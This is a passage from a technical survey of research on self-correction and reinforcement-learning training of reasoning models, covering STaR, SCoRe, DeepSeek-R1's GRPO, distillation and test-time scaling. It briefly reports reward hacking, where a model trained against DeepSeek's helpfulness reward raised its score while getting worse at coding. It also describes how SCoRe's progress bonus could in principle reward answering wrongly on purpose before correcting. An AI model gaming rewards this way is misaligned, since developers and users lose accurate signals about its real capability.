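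Comparisons can also be unfair if one method uses more model calls than the other. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported that this outperformed single-model methods on six tasks. Huang and colleagues tested debate on all of GSM8K with three copies of GPT-3.5 and compared it with a majority vote over the same number of answers. A single answer scored 76.7%.

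| Answers generated | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | no debate yet | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% (one round) | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% (two rounds) | 88.2% |

A vote over three answers gave most of debate's advantage over a single answer. Adding the six answers that copies of the model wrote after reading each other's work gained half a point, while adding six more independent answers gained 5.7 points. This is probably because copies that read each other's work come to share mistakes, and a vote works best when mistakes differ.

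### Finding a mistake and fixing it

Revision can fail because the model doesn't notice its mistake or because it can't fix it. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested these abilities separately. It used 2,186 chains of thought that PaLM 2, a Google model, wrote for five artificial tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically and tracking objects as people swap them. For four of the tasks, people without special training marked the first wrong step, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program did most of the marking for the fifth task, which was to close sequences of brackets.

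Tyen and colleagues then asked five models to identify the first wrong step, if there was one. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time when it judged each step separately. Many of the mistakes they had to find were simple, such as leaving one of four words out of an intermediate list in a word-sorting problem. Asking for more thorough checks also led the models to report more mistakes in chains of thought that had none.

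To test whether PaLM 2 could fix its mistakes, the researchers gave its scaffold the true position of the first one. The scaffold deleted that step and everything after it, sampled a different step in its place, and let the model continue from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Doing the same at a random position corrected 5% to 22%, so some of the benefit came from trying again.

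The paper's title slightly overstates how well models correct errors. Even with the exact location of the mistake, a single new attempt corrected fewer than half of the wrong answers on every task. It also made up to 11% of the right answers wrong, since a chain of thought can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. The size of these losses is uncertain because four of the tasks had only 45 right answers each.

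Tyen and colleagues simulated imperfect error-finders and estimated that, on most tasks, the method must locate mistakes with about 60% to 70% accuracy before the share of wrong answers it corrects exceeds the share of right answers it spoils. GPT-4 and a small model they trained to find mistakes both fell short of this accuracy, though the small model beat a much larger prompted model on four of the five tasks.

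By contrast, *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) found that hints about an error's location made all three tested models worse at correcting mathematics solutions. The results may differ because Tyen and colleagues deleted the wrong step, so it could no longer influence the next tokens. With a hint, the mistake can still influence them if the old solution remains in the prompt.

### The break-even rule

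Whether revision pays depends on how many answers the model repairs and how many it spoils. Let $p$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $d$ the share of right answers that it spoils. After revision, the right answers are those that survived, $p(1-d)$, plus those newly repaired, $(1-p)r$. Subtracting the original accuracy $p$ gives the change:

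$$\Delta = (1-p)r - pd$$

This is positive when $r > p(r+d)$, or equivalently when

$$p < \frac{r}{r+d}$$

Suppose a model repairs 20% of its wrong answers and spoils only 5% of its right ones. The break-even accuracy is 0.20/0.25 = 0.80.

| First accuracy $p$ | Gained, $(1-p)r$ | Lost, $pd$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.03 | +0.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.0475 | −0.0375 |

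A model that starts at 95% accuracy has 19 right answers for every wrong one. To gain anything at the same repair rate, it would have to spoil less than about 1% of its right answers. An answer key makes $d$ zero, which is why revision could not lower accuracy in Huang and colleagues' first condition.

A model can change a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones and still lose accuracy if most of its answers were right to begin with. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones, but its accuracy fell by 6.4 points from about 88%. Tyen and colleagues give a similar example for the object-tracking task. At the rates they measured for fixing wrong answers and spoiling right ones, a model that starts at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, and one that starts at 99% would fall to 92.8%.

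Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured these rates for 29 models with downloadable weights on GSM8K, yes-or-no reading questions and questions about cause and effect. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on the reading questions both corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers. The 8B model also made 19.1% of its right answers wrong, but it gained 25.5 points because it had started at 17.4%. The 70B model made only 5.4% of its right answers wrong, but it lost 1.1 points because it had started at 89%. The 8B model's first score is very low for grade-school problems, so part of its gain may reflect a poor first attempt, a criticism Huang and colleagues made of Self-Refine.

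The rates $r$ and $d$ depend partly on how the revision prompt is worded. Zhang tried five revision instructions with 11 models on the reading questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording did the least damage, while more forceful requests to switch spoiled more answers than they repaired. The repair rate may also fall as models improve, because the remaining errors are harder to repair. Li reports that GPT-3.5, with an accuracy of 66%, repaired 26.8% of its errors, while a DeepSeek model with an accuracy of 94% repaired 16.7%. But the DeepSeek model made only about 30 errors on 500 questions, so its repair rate is based on about five repairs. Yang and colleagues, who state the same break-even rule, found that revision barely changed the mathematics scores of two reasoning models.

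Revising only the answers that look doubtful can keep the repairs and avoid the losses. Zhang trained small classifiers to choose which answers to revise, using information such as the model's confidence in its first answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on the causal questions, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but revising selectively produced none of that gain. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't show that the classifiers' test data was independent of the choices made while building them.

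### When checking is easier than answering

Defenders of self-correction can point to tasks where a model can check an answer much more easily than produce one. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research up to May 2024, gives several examples. A model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name separately. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Finding a solution may take a long search, but checking one takes a single calculation.

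The survey also set conditions for a fair test. To show that a model can improve its answers unaided, researchers must use the best first prompt they can write and keep the model and information the same throughout, without access to the correct answers. If the scaffold searches the web while revising, it should also be able to search before answering the first time. To show that revision is better than other methods, researchers must compare it with alternatives, such as a majority vote, that use a similar amount of computation. Under these conditions, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which prompting a model for feedback on its own work succeeded on general tasks. They found that revision did work with reliable external feedback, such as the results of running a program.

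In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested the argument about easy checking on more recent models. Their clearest case is Boolean satisfiability, in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula is true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. All five models improved. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large from 34.6% to 65.0%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong.

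Results on other reasoning tests were less consistent. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong, for a small net loss. On that benchmark, the average gain was larger for subtasks whose answers two language models had rated as easier to verify.

A model can score higher after revising its answers even if it can't recognize its mistakes. On expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20.0% after revision. The published counts imply that it changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 17% of its wrong answers. Its accuracy still rose because so few of its first answers were right. If 13.5% is no better than guessing, choosing another option at random might have helped nearly as much.

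Stav and colleagues compared revised answers with first answers, but not with a majority vote or other ways to use the extra calls. Their results therefore support the claim that unaided revision can improve some answers, but not that it is the best use of those calls. For Boolean formulas, an ordinary program can check every candidate with very little computation.

Training is another way to get better feedback. Kamoi and colleagues found that it enabled self-correction on many tasks when developers had enough data. But many of the methods used more than 100,000 examples of feedback, often generated by a stronger model. Developers of the strongest models have no stronger model to generate these examples, so they would need people to write them.

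## Training models to reason with reinforcement learning

If a model can write its own training examples and an automatic check can grade them, developers don't need people or a stronger model to write them. This requires only questions with known answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were trained this way. Several problems with this kind of training had already appeared in two earlier methods, STaR and SCoRe.

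### STaR

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, with about ten worked solutions and had it reason through thousands of questions. They kept only the chains of thought that ended in the right answer and fine-tuned GPT-J on them. The improved model then attempted the questions again, and they repeated the process until accuracy stopped rising. In each round, they fine-tuned the original GPT-J rather than the latest version to avoid overfitting.

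In this loop, the model learns nothing from a question it never gets right. For those questions, the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, had the model write reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training.

On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J scored 36.6% with a chain-of-thought prompt and 60.0% after training on the answers alone. With STaR, it scored 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% of a GPT-3 model 30 times larger trained on answers alone. On GSM8K, STaR raised the score from 3.1% to 10.7%, and the hints made little difference.

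STaR checks only the final answer, so it also trains the model on bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. On a five-option question, a random guess is right one time in five. Drawing more varied samples produced more right answers but worse models, because more of those answers came from bad reasoning.

Zelikman and colleagues also showed that their loop approximates reinforcement learning. Let $x_i$ be a question and $y_i$ its correct answer, let $\hat{r}_i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ be the reasoning and answer that the model samples, and let $J$ be the expected number of correct answers. The change in the parameters that raises $J$ fastest is

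$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\, \nabla \log p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{r}_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 0 for a wrong answer, so failed attempts drop out of the sum. R1's training also uses failed attempts, making them less probable.

### SCoRe, and why imitating corrections failed

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models for the kind of revision that prompting had failed to produce. The model answers a question, receives a message that "there might be an error in the solution above", and answers again without being told whether its first answer was right.

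Before turning to reinforcement learning, they tried imitation. They collected answers to MATH problems from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, and fine-tuned the model on examples in which a wrong answer comes before a right one. The last two columns below give shares of all 500 test problems.

| Training | First answer | Second answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
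| STaR, on the model's successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Imitation failed partly because the examples contained the mistakes of the untrained model. The model's mistakes changed during training, so it got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones, a problem called distribution shift. It also learned not to change its answers. After training that included pairs in which both answers were right, it never changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one.

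Reinforcement learning avoids the distribution shift because the model trains on its current mistakes. But when Kumar and colleagues simply rewarded correct second answers, the model again stopped changing its answers. On the training problems, giving the best possible first answer and repeating it earns as much reward as correcting a mistake.

SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In the first stage, the model earns a reward only for its second answer, and a penalty keeps its first answer close to what the original model would write. The model can raise its reward only by revising better. The penalty is based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which re-implemented SCoRe to compare it with newer methods, made this penalty ten times as heavy as the ordinary one.

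In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, $r_1$ and $r_2$, which are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second answer also earns a bonus for progress:

$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

If $\alpha = 2$, for example, the total reward for both answers is 3 for correcting a mistake, 2 for two right answers, 0 for two wrong ones and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. Since correcting a mistake is rewarded more than answering correctly twice, the model could in principle learn to give a wrong answer first and then correct it. This doesn't seem to have happened on MATH, where first answers scored 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

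In one test problem, a number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and the model had to find the remainder of a product that reduces to 4 × 6 × 8. It first multiplied these numbers to get 192 and wrongly gave the remainder as 1. On the second attempt, it replaced the 8 with its remainder, 1, got 24, and correctly answered 3.

Kumar and colleagues report that training with SCoRe improved self-correction on MATH by 15.6 points. The untrained model lost 11.2 points of accuracy on its second answer, while the trained model gained 4.4. Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The untrained model corrected about 10% of its wrong answers and changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones; with SCoRe, these rates were 14.5% and 2.3%. By the break-even rule, a second attempt at the SCoRe rates raises accuracy for any model whose first-attempt accuracy is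 below about 86%. On the HumanEval programming problems, a Gemini 1.0 Pro model trained with SCoRe rose from 52.4% to 64.6% on its second attempt, while the untrained model rose from 53.7% to 56.7%.

The method also outperformed majority voting when both used the same number of solutions per problem, a comparison that Kamoi and colleagues call for whenever a paper claims that revision beats the alternatives. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent samples gained 7.4 points, while drawing 16 samples and revising each once gained 10.5 points.

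### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

In September 2024, the same month Kumar and colleagues published SCoRe, OpenAI announced that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning on its chains of thought. o1 outperformed GPT-4o on the 2024 AIME (a pass@1 of 74.4%, compared with 9.3%), on MATH (94.8%, compared with 60.3%), and on the programming-contest site Codeforces (a rating of 1,673, compared with 808).

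OpenAI also published two charts showing that o1's accuracy on AIME rose with the computation used for reinforcement learning and with the computation used to answer each question. Both charts plotted computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain required multiplying the computation.

The announcement did not name the algorithm, explain how OpenAI calculated the reward, describe the training questions or give the amount of computation. OpenAI stated that o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes", and supported this with selected examples rather than a measurement. It showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, citing user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor an unaltered chain of thought. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether o1 depended on step-by-step labels, a search procedure or something simpler.

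### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Four months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described two models. R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, which showed that a simple method was enough. R1 went through further training stages that made it more useful.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1 both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. The base model had learned only to predict text, mainly from web pages and e-books. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the usual training on human-written answers because they often leave out the steps where the writer checks the work, and they might restrict what the model tries.

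DeepSeek placed every question in a template that described a conversation in which an assistant reasons before answering. The template told the model to put the reasoning and the answer between separate markers, but gave no advice on how to reason. The questions came from mathematics, programming and other subjects where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to grade them.

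Each training step worked as follows.

1. The system took 32 questions and put each one into the template.
2. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, 512 in all.
3. A program scored each response. It gave a reward for a correct final answer, which it checked against the answer key or by running tests, and an equally weighted reward for using the markers properly.
4. The system compared each response's reward with those of the other 15 responses to the same question.
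5. The training procedure adjusted the parameters to make the better responses more probable and the worse ones less probable.

### The GRPO objective

Steps 4 and 5 use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It adjusts the parameters to maximize this quantity:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

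$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}, \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions $q$ and the responses sampled for them.
- $G$ is the number of responses per question, here 16, and $o_i$ is the $i$-th response.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\theta$ is its parameters. $\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ is the probability it gives to the response.
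- $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the model that wrote the responses. It can differ from $\pi_\theta$ because the system generated 8,192 responses at a time and used them for 16 successive updates.
- $\rho_i$ is the ratio of these probabilities. A value of 1.1 means that the response is now 10% more probable than when the model wrote it.
- $r_i$ is the reward, and $A_i$ is the advantage, which measures how far the reward is above or below the group's average in standard deviations (std).
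- $\varepsilon$ limits how much credit a change in probability can earn. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of that range.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps. $D_{KL}$ is the divergence from it, and $\beta$, here 0.001, is the weight of that penalty.

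Suppose that 4 of the 16 responses are correct and all 16 use the markers properly, so the format reward cancels out. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The advantages are

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58$$

The rarer outcome gets the larger weight. If 15 of the 16 were correct, each correct response would have an advantage of only +0.26 and the wrong one −3.87. If all 16 were correct or all were wrong, every reward would equal the average and the model would learn nothing about reasoning from the question. The most useful questions are therefore ones the model sometimes solves.

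The clipping matters once an update has changed the probabilities. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a correct response that has become 1.2 times as probable earns no credit for further increases. This keeps one batch from changing the model too much. DeepSeek set a far looser limit of $\varepsilon = 10$ in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning because a low limit removed the learning signal for many tokens.

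GRPO needs fewer computing resources than PPO, the older algorithm it replaced. PPO compares rewards with the predictions of a second network, called a value model, which is usually about as large as the model being trained. The value model has to predict the final reward from a partial response, which is difficult when the model being trained may later reverse what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. When DeepSeek compared the two on MATH, a carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO, so GRPO's advantage is mostly that it uses fewer resources and is more convenient.

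### What changed during training

Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting raised accuracy to 86.7%. On the hardest level of MATH problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The run took roughly 198 hours on 512 processors. DeepSeek puts its cost at $202,000, excluding the cost of training the base model.

The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward depended on length. At training step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

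DeepSeek counted how many times its model used ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". The total count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, turned up occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. But longer responses contain more of most words, and the surge in "wait" came around the time the length limit changed. These counts alone can't show that the model was checking its work more often per reasoning step.

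The paper's best-known example comes from a partly trained version of the model. While solving an equation with nested square roots, the model wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started again from the original equation. The paper prints only parts of this response, and the algebra printed before the interruption is correct. The example shows the model reconsidering its approach, but not clearly fixing an error.

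R1-Zero's base model may also have been trained on such reasoning. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in its training data included many answers generated by OpenAI models. To test whether this mattered, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-following version. So the method can work without examples from o1, though researchers still dispute whether it creates checking behavior or strengthens behavior already present in the base model.

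### Why rewarding the final answer can favor checking

R1-Zero's training has no specific reward for checking or backtracking. But every token in a response receives the same advantage, so training makes any behavior more likely if it appears more often in correct responses than in wrong ones.

Suppose the model solves a question 30% of the time when it goes straight to an answer. In some responses, it checks its work, which repairs 25% of the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones. Those responses succeed $0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.25 = 46\%$ of the time. If half the responses in a group include a check, the responses with a check have an average advantage of about +0.16, and the others about −0.16. Training then makes checking more common on questions like this one.

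The same break-even rule applies to prompted revision. On a question the model already solves 90% of the time, the same check would lower its success rate to 88%, so training would discourage it. The reward also favors good checks over bad ones, since a response that catches a real mistake is more likely to end correctly than one that raises a false alarm. Training can therefore improve the repair and spoiling rates, which prompting alone leaves unchanged.

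R1-Zero's format also helps the model learn to correct itself. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model isn't penalized for a wrong start if it recovers. SCoRe graded both a first and a second answer, so it had to prevent the model from perfecting the first and then repeating it.

Rewarding whole responses gives useless text in a correct response the same credit as the steps that mattered. DeepSeek reports that even the finished R1 sometimes reasoned for too long about simple questions.

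### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The model was also poor at following instructions. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it in four stages.

In the first stage, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, which produced a version called Dev1. R1-Zero generated the original examples, and DeepSeek kept those with correct answers. People rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.

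The second stage used reinforcement learning much like R1-Zero's, with an added reward for the share of words in the right language, and produced Dev2. In the third stage, DeepSeek had Dev2 generate many solutions and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set to make Dev3. The last stage was more reinforcement learning, which combined the automatic checks with learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

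The table shows how the versions did on AIME, GPQA Diamond and three other tests. LiveCodeBench consists of recent programming-contest problems, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about format, and in AlpacaEval a language model compares replies to everyday requests.

| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 50.0% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
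| Dev1 | 59.0% | 66.1% | 57.5% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | 74.0% | 70.7% | 63.5% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | 78.1% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The extra stages did much more for usability than for mathematics or science. R1's AIME score is only two points above R1-Zero's, and its GPQA score is four points lower. Among the reasoning tests, only programming improved much. R1 also solved 75% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, which took place after its training, so memorized questions can't explain most of its ability. R1 could not yet call tools such as search engines while it reasoned.

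### Why DeepSeek avoided learned reward models

Process reward models had worked well for Lightman and colleagues, but DeepSeek tried them as the reward and gave them up. DeepSeek had trouble defining a single step in general reasoning and telling whether a step was correct. Labels from models were not good enough, and paying people to label steps would have cost too much at this scale.

The larger problem was reward hacking, in which the model learns to produce responses that score well without being good. Cobbe and colleagues saw a mild form of this when their verifier had too many samples to choose from. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it keeps adjusting the model towards whatever the verifier overrates. In one of DeepSeek's runs with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used its preference-based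 rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

This restricts the method to tasks with dependable checks. *DeepSeek-R1* names writing as a task for which such checks are difficult to build.

### Distillation into small models

A small model can learn to reason by training on a large one's output, a process called distillation. DeepSeek fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage. It used no reinforcement learning on them.

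The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. When DeepSeek instead trained a Qwen model of that size with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored only 47.0%. The 1.5-billion-parameter fine-tuned model scored 28.9% on the AIME, three times GPT-4o's score, but 33.8% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, where GPT-4o scored 49.9%. The small model had learned to work through mathematics problems without gaining a larger model's knowledge of science.

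Imitation had failed for Kumar and colleagues, who ruled out using a stronger teacher. It succeeded here, probably because the examples came from a much stronger model and each contained a complete line of reasoning. Distillation doesn't solve the problem of how to get the best model to reason, since someone has to train the teacher first.

### The method in 2026

Developers still use GRPO and close variants of it. The variant DAPO discards questions on which every response is right or every response is wrong, since they provide no comparison. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO and also omits the KL penalty to encourage exploration. Another variant, GSPO, computes the probability ratio over the whole response instead of separately for each token, as most GRPO software does. This makes training more stable, according to *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*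 (2026).

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) repeated the R1-Zero experiment with a trillion-parameter base model. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, it scored 84.2% on the 2026 AIME, while a 104-billion-parameter model scored 65.3%. But the larger model's responses had become so long and repetitive that they threatened to destabilize training. Tang and colleagues had the model write several solutions to each question, kept the shortest correct one, cut the passages it judged redundant, and retrained the original base model on the edited solutions. This method, which is similar to STaR's loop, raised the score to 88.1%. A second stage of reinforcement learning, in which long responses no longer counted for more than short ones, raised it to 92.5%. GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models in their comparison, scored 98.3%.

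In Tang and colleagues' tests on the smaller model, the algorithms that learned fastest were the least stable. Removing the KL penalty made the reward collapse, although other groups train without it. Tang and colleagues also dropped the penalty in the second stage, when the model had a better starting point.

Rewards have become less strictly rule-based. As questions got harder and their answers could take several valid forms, Tang and colleagues replaced exact matching with a language model that compares each response with a reference answer. DeepSeek had found this kind of judge fairly resistant to reward hacking when answers are short.

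*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using fine-tuning and then GRPO to train a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics, programming and work as an agent. DeepSeek then combines the experts through on-policy distillation, in which a single student model writes responses and learns to match the probabilities that the experts give to them. Training the student on its own responses, including its mistakes, avoids the distribution shift that Kumar and colleagues found when they trained a model on a fixed set of corrections.

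## How accuracy changes as a model reasons for longer

Once training has taught a model to reason at length, a user or scaffold can still change how long it reasons about a particular question. In OpenAI's chart of o1's accuracy on AIME, the points rose in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of test-time compute. If $C$ is the computation per question, such a line has the form

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_2 C$$

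Here $b$ is the number of points gained each time the computation doubles. If $b$ were 5, raising accuracy from 50% to 60% would take four times the computation, and raising it from 50% to 70% would take 16 times. The line can't continue forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The line describes average accuracy over a whole test, which can rise even if longer reasoning makes some correct answers wrong.

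### Effort settings and token budgets

Many services let users choose a reasoning effort. OpenAI's settings run from "none" to "max", and reasoning tokens cost the same as output tokens, according to *Exstill* (2026). *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that settings with the same name can work differently. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow an effort keyword in their instructions. With Qwen3, the software interrupts the reasoning when it reaches a budget. Kimi K3's developers penalized the model during training for exceeding a token budget set for each problem. None of these methods guarantees that a higher setting does at least as well as a lower one on every question.

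Stating a limit on reasoning length in the prompt works badly. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that their model kept to a stated token limit in only two of five test runs, because it couldn't count its tokens reliably. When they limited the number of steps instead, it wrote fewer but longer steps.

Budget forcing is a method of controlling the length of a model's reasoning from outside. To end the reasoning, the software inserts the marker that normally closes it, and the model gives its best answer so far. To prolong the reasoning, the software blocks that marker and appends the word "Wait" instead. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After "Wait" was added, it reread the question, counted again and found three.

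### s1 and its 1,000 examples

Muennighoff and colleagues looked for the simplest way to train a model whose accuracy rises as it reasons for longer, as o1's does. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had a Gemini model write out its reasoning for each. They removed badly formatted examples and most questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve. From the rest, they sampled 1,000 examples across 50 fields, favoring those with long reasoning. Only 53.6% of these had correct answers, which they accepted because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the set took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

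| Version | AIME 2024 | MATH, 500 problems | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After the training | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| With budget forcing | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the training, but some of that gain is due to extra computation because the trained model also reasons for longer. Budget forcing, in which software blocks the model from ending its reasoning, added only two correct answers on the 30 AIME problems from both versions of the 2024 contest. Accuracy stopped rising after six blocks, and blocking too often could send the model into a loop.

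Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, argues that s1's accuracy rises as the limit on its reasoning is relaxed mostly because tight limits force it to answer before it has finished. Wu found the same pattern in ordinary models that had never trained on long reasoning. Relaxing a limit can at most restore a model's usual accuracy, whereas o1's extra computation was meant to exceed what a model could do before.

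Adding "Wait" changed accuracy much less. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 77.8% on the AIME problems whether "Wait" was added zero, one or two times, and it almost always repeated its answer. Qwen2.5-72B's score rose from 15.6% to 18.9%. When asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, one model answered wrongly, corrected itself after the first "Wait", and returned to the wrong answer after the second.

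Extending reasoning too far can lower accuracy substantially. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) lengthened the reasoning of three small models distilled from R1. In one case, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average length went from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. They also found that forcing one model to reason for longer made its answers more varied. Some variety helps if the model's usual answer is wrong, but too much spreads the answers over many wrong ones. They call the early gain an illusion because they attribute it to this variety, although accuracy did rise.

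The two groups also disagree about whether to use tokens on one long chain or several shorter ones. Muennighoff and colleagues favored the long chain because s1 was more accurate than a majority vote over 64 samples from its base model. But s1 had extra training that the base model didn't, so this comparison doesn't show which method is better. Ghosal and colleagues compared both methods using the same models and token budget, and majority voting was more accurate.

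### The peak in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning

Forcing a model to keep reasoning may create conditions that did not occur in its training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how R1's accuracy varied with the length of its reasoning when nothing forced it to continue. The researchers sampled 50 solutions to each of the 30 AIME problems and sorted each problem's solutions into five groups by length. Accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell, both on average and on several individual problems.

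Multiplication showed a similar pattern, but only at medium difficulty. When R1 multiplied numbers of seven to 11 digits, its accuracy rose and then fell as it reasoned for longer. It was always right with numbers of up to six digits and nearly always wrong with numbers of more than 12, however long it reasoned.

The researchers suggest two reasons why very long chains fail. R1 may start with a bad approach and keep trying until it gives up, or it may find the right answer, wrongly reject it and settle on another. They say their results are not evidence against test-time scaling, since a problem may still need a long chain. They also found signs of a peak in accuracy for Qwen3 and gpt-oss.

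On grade-school math problems, much of R1's reasoning was unnecessary. With no limit, it used an average of 1,388 tokens per GSM8K problem, and a cap that nearly halved this made little difference to accuracy.

### Why long chains fail more often

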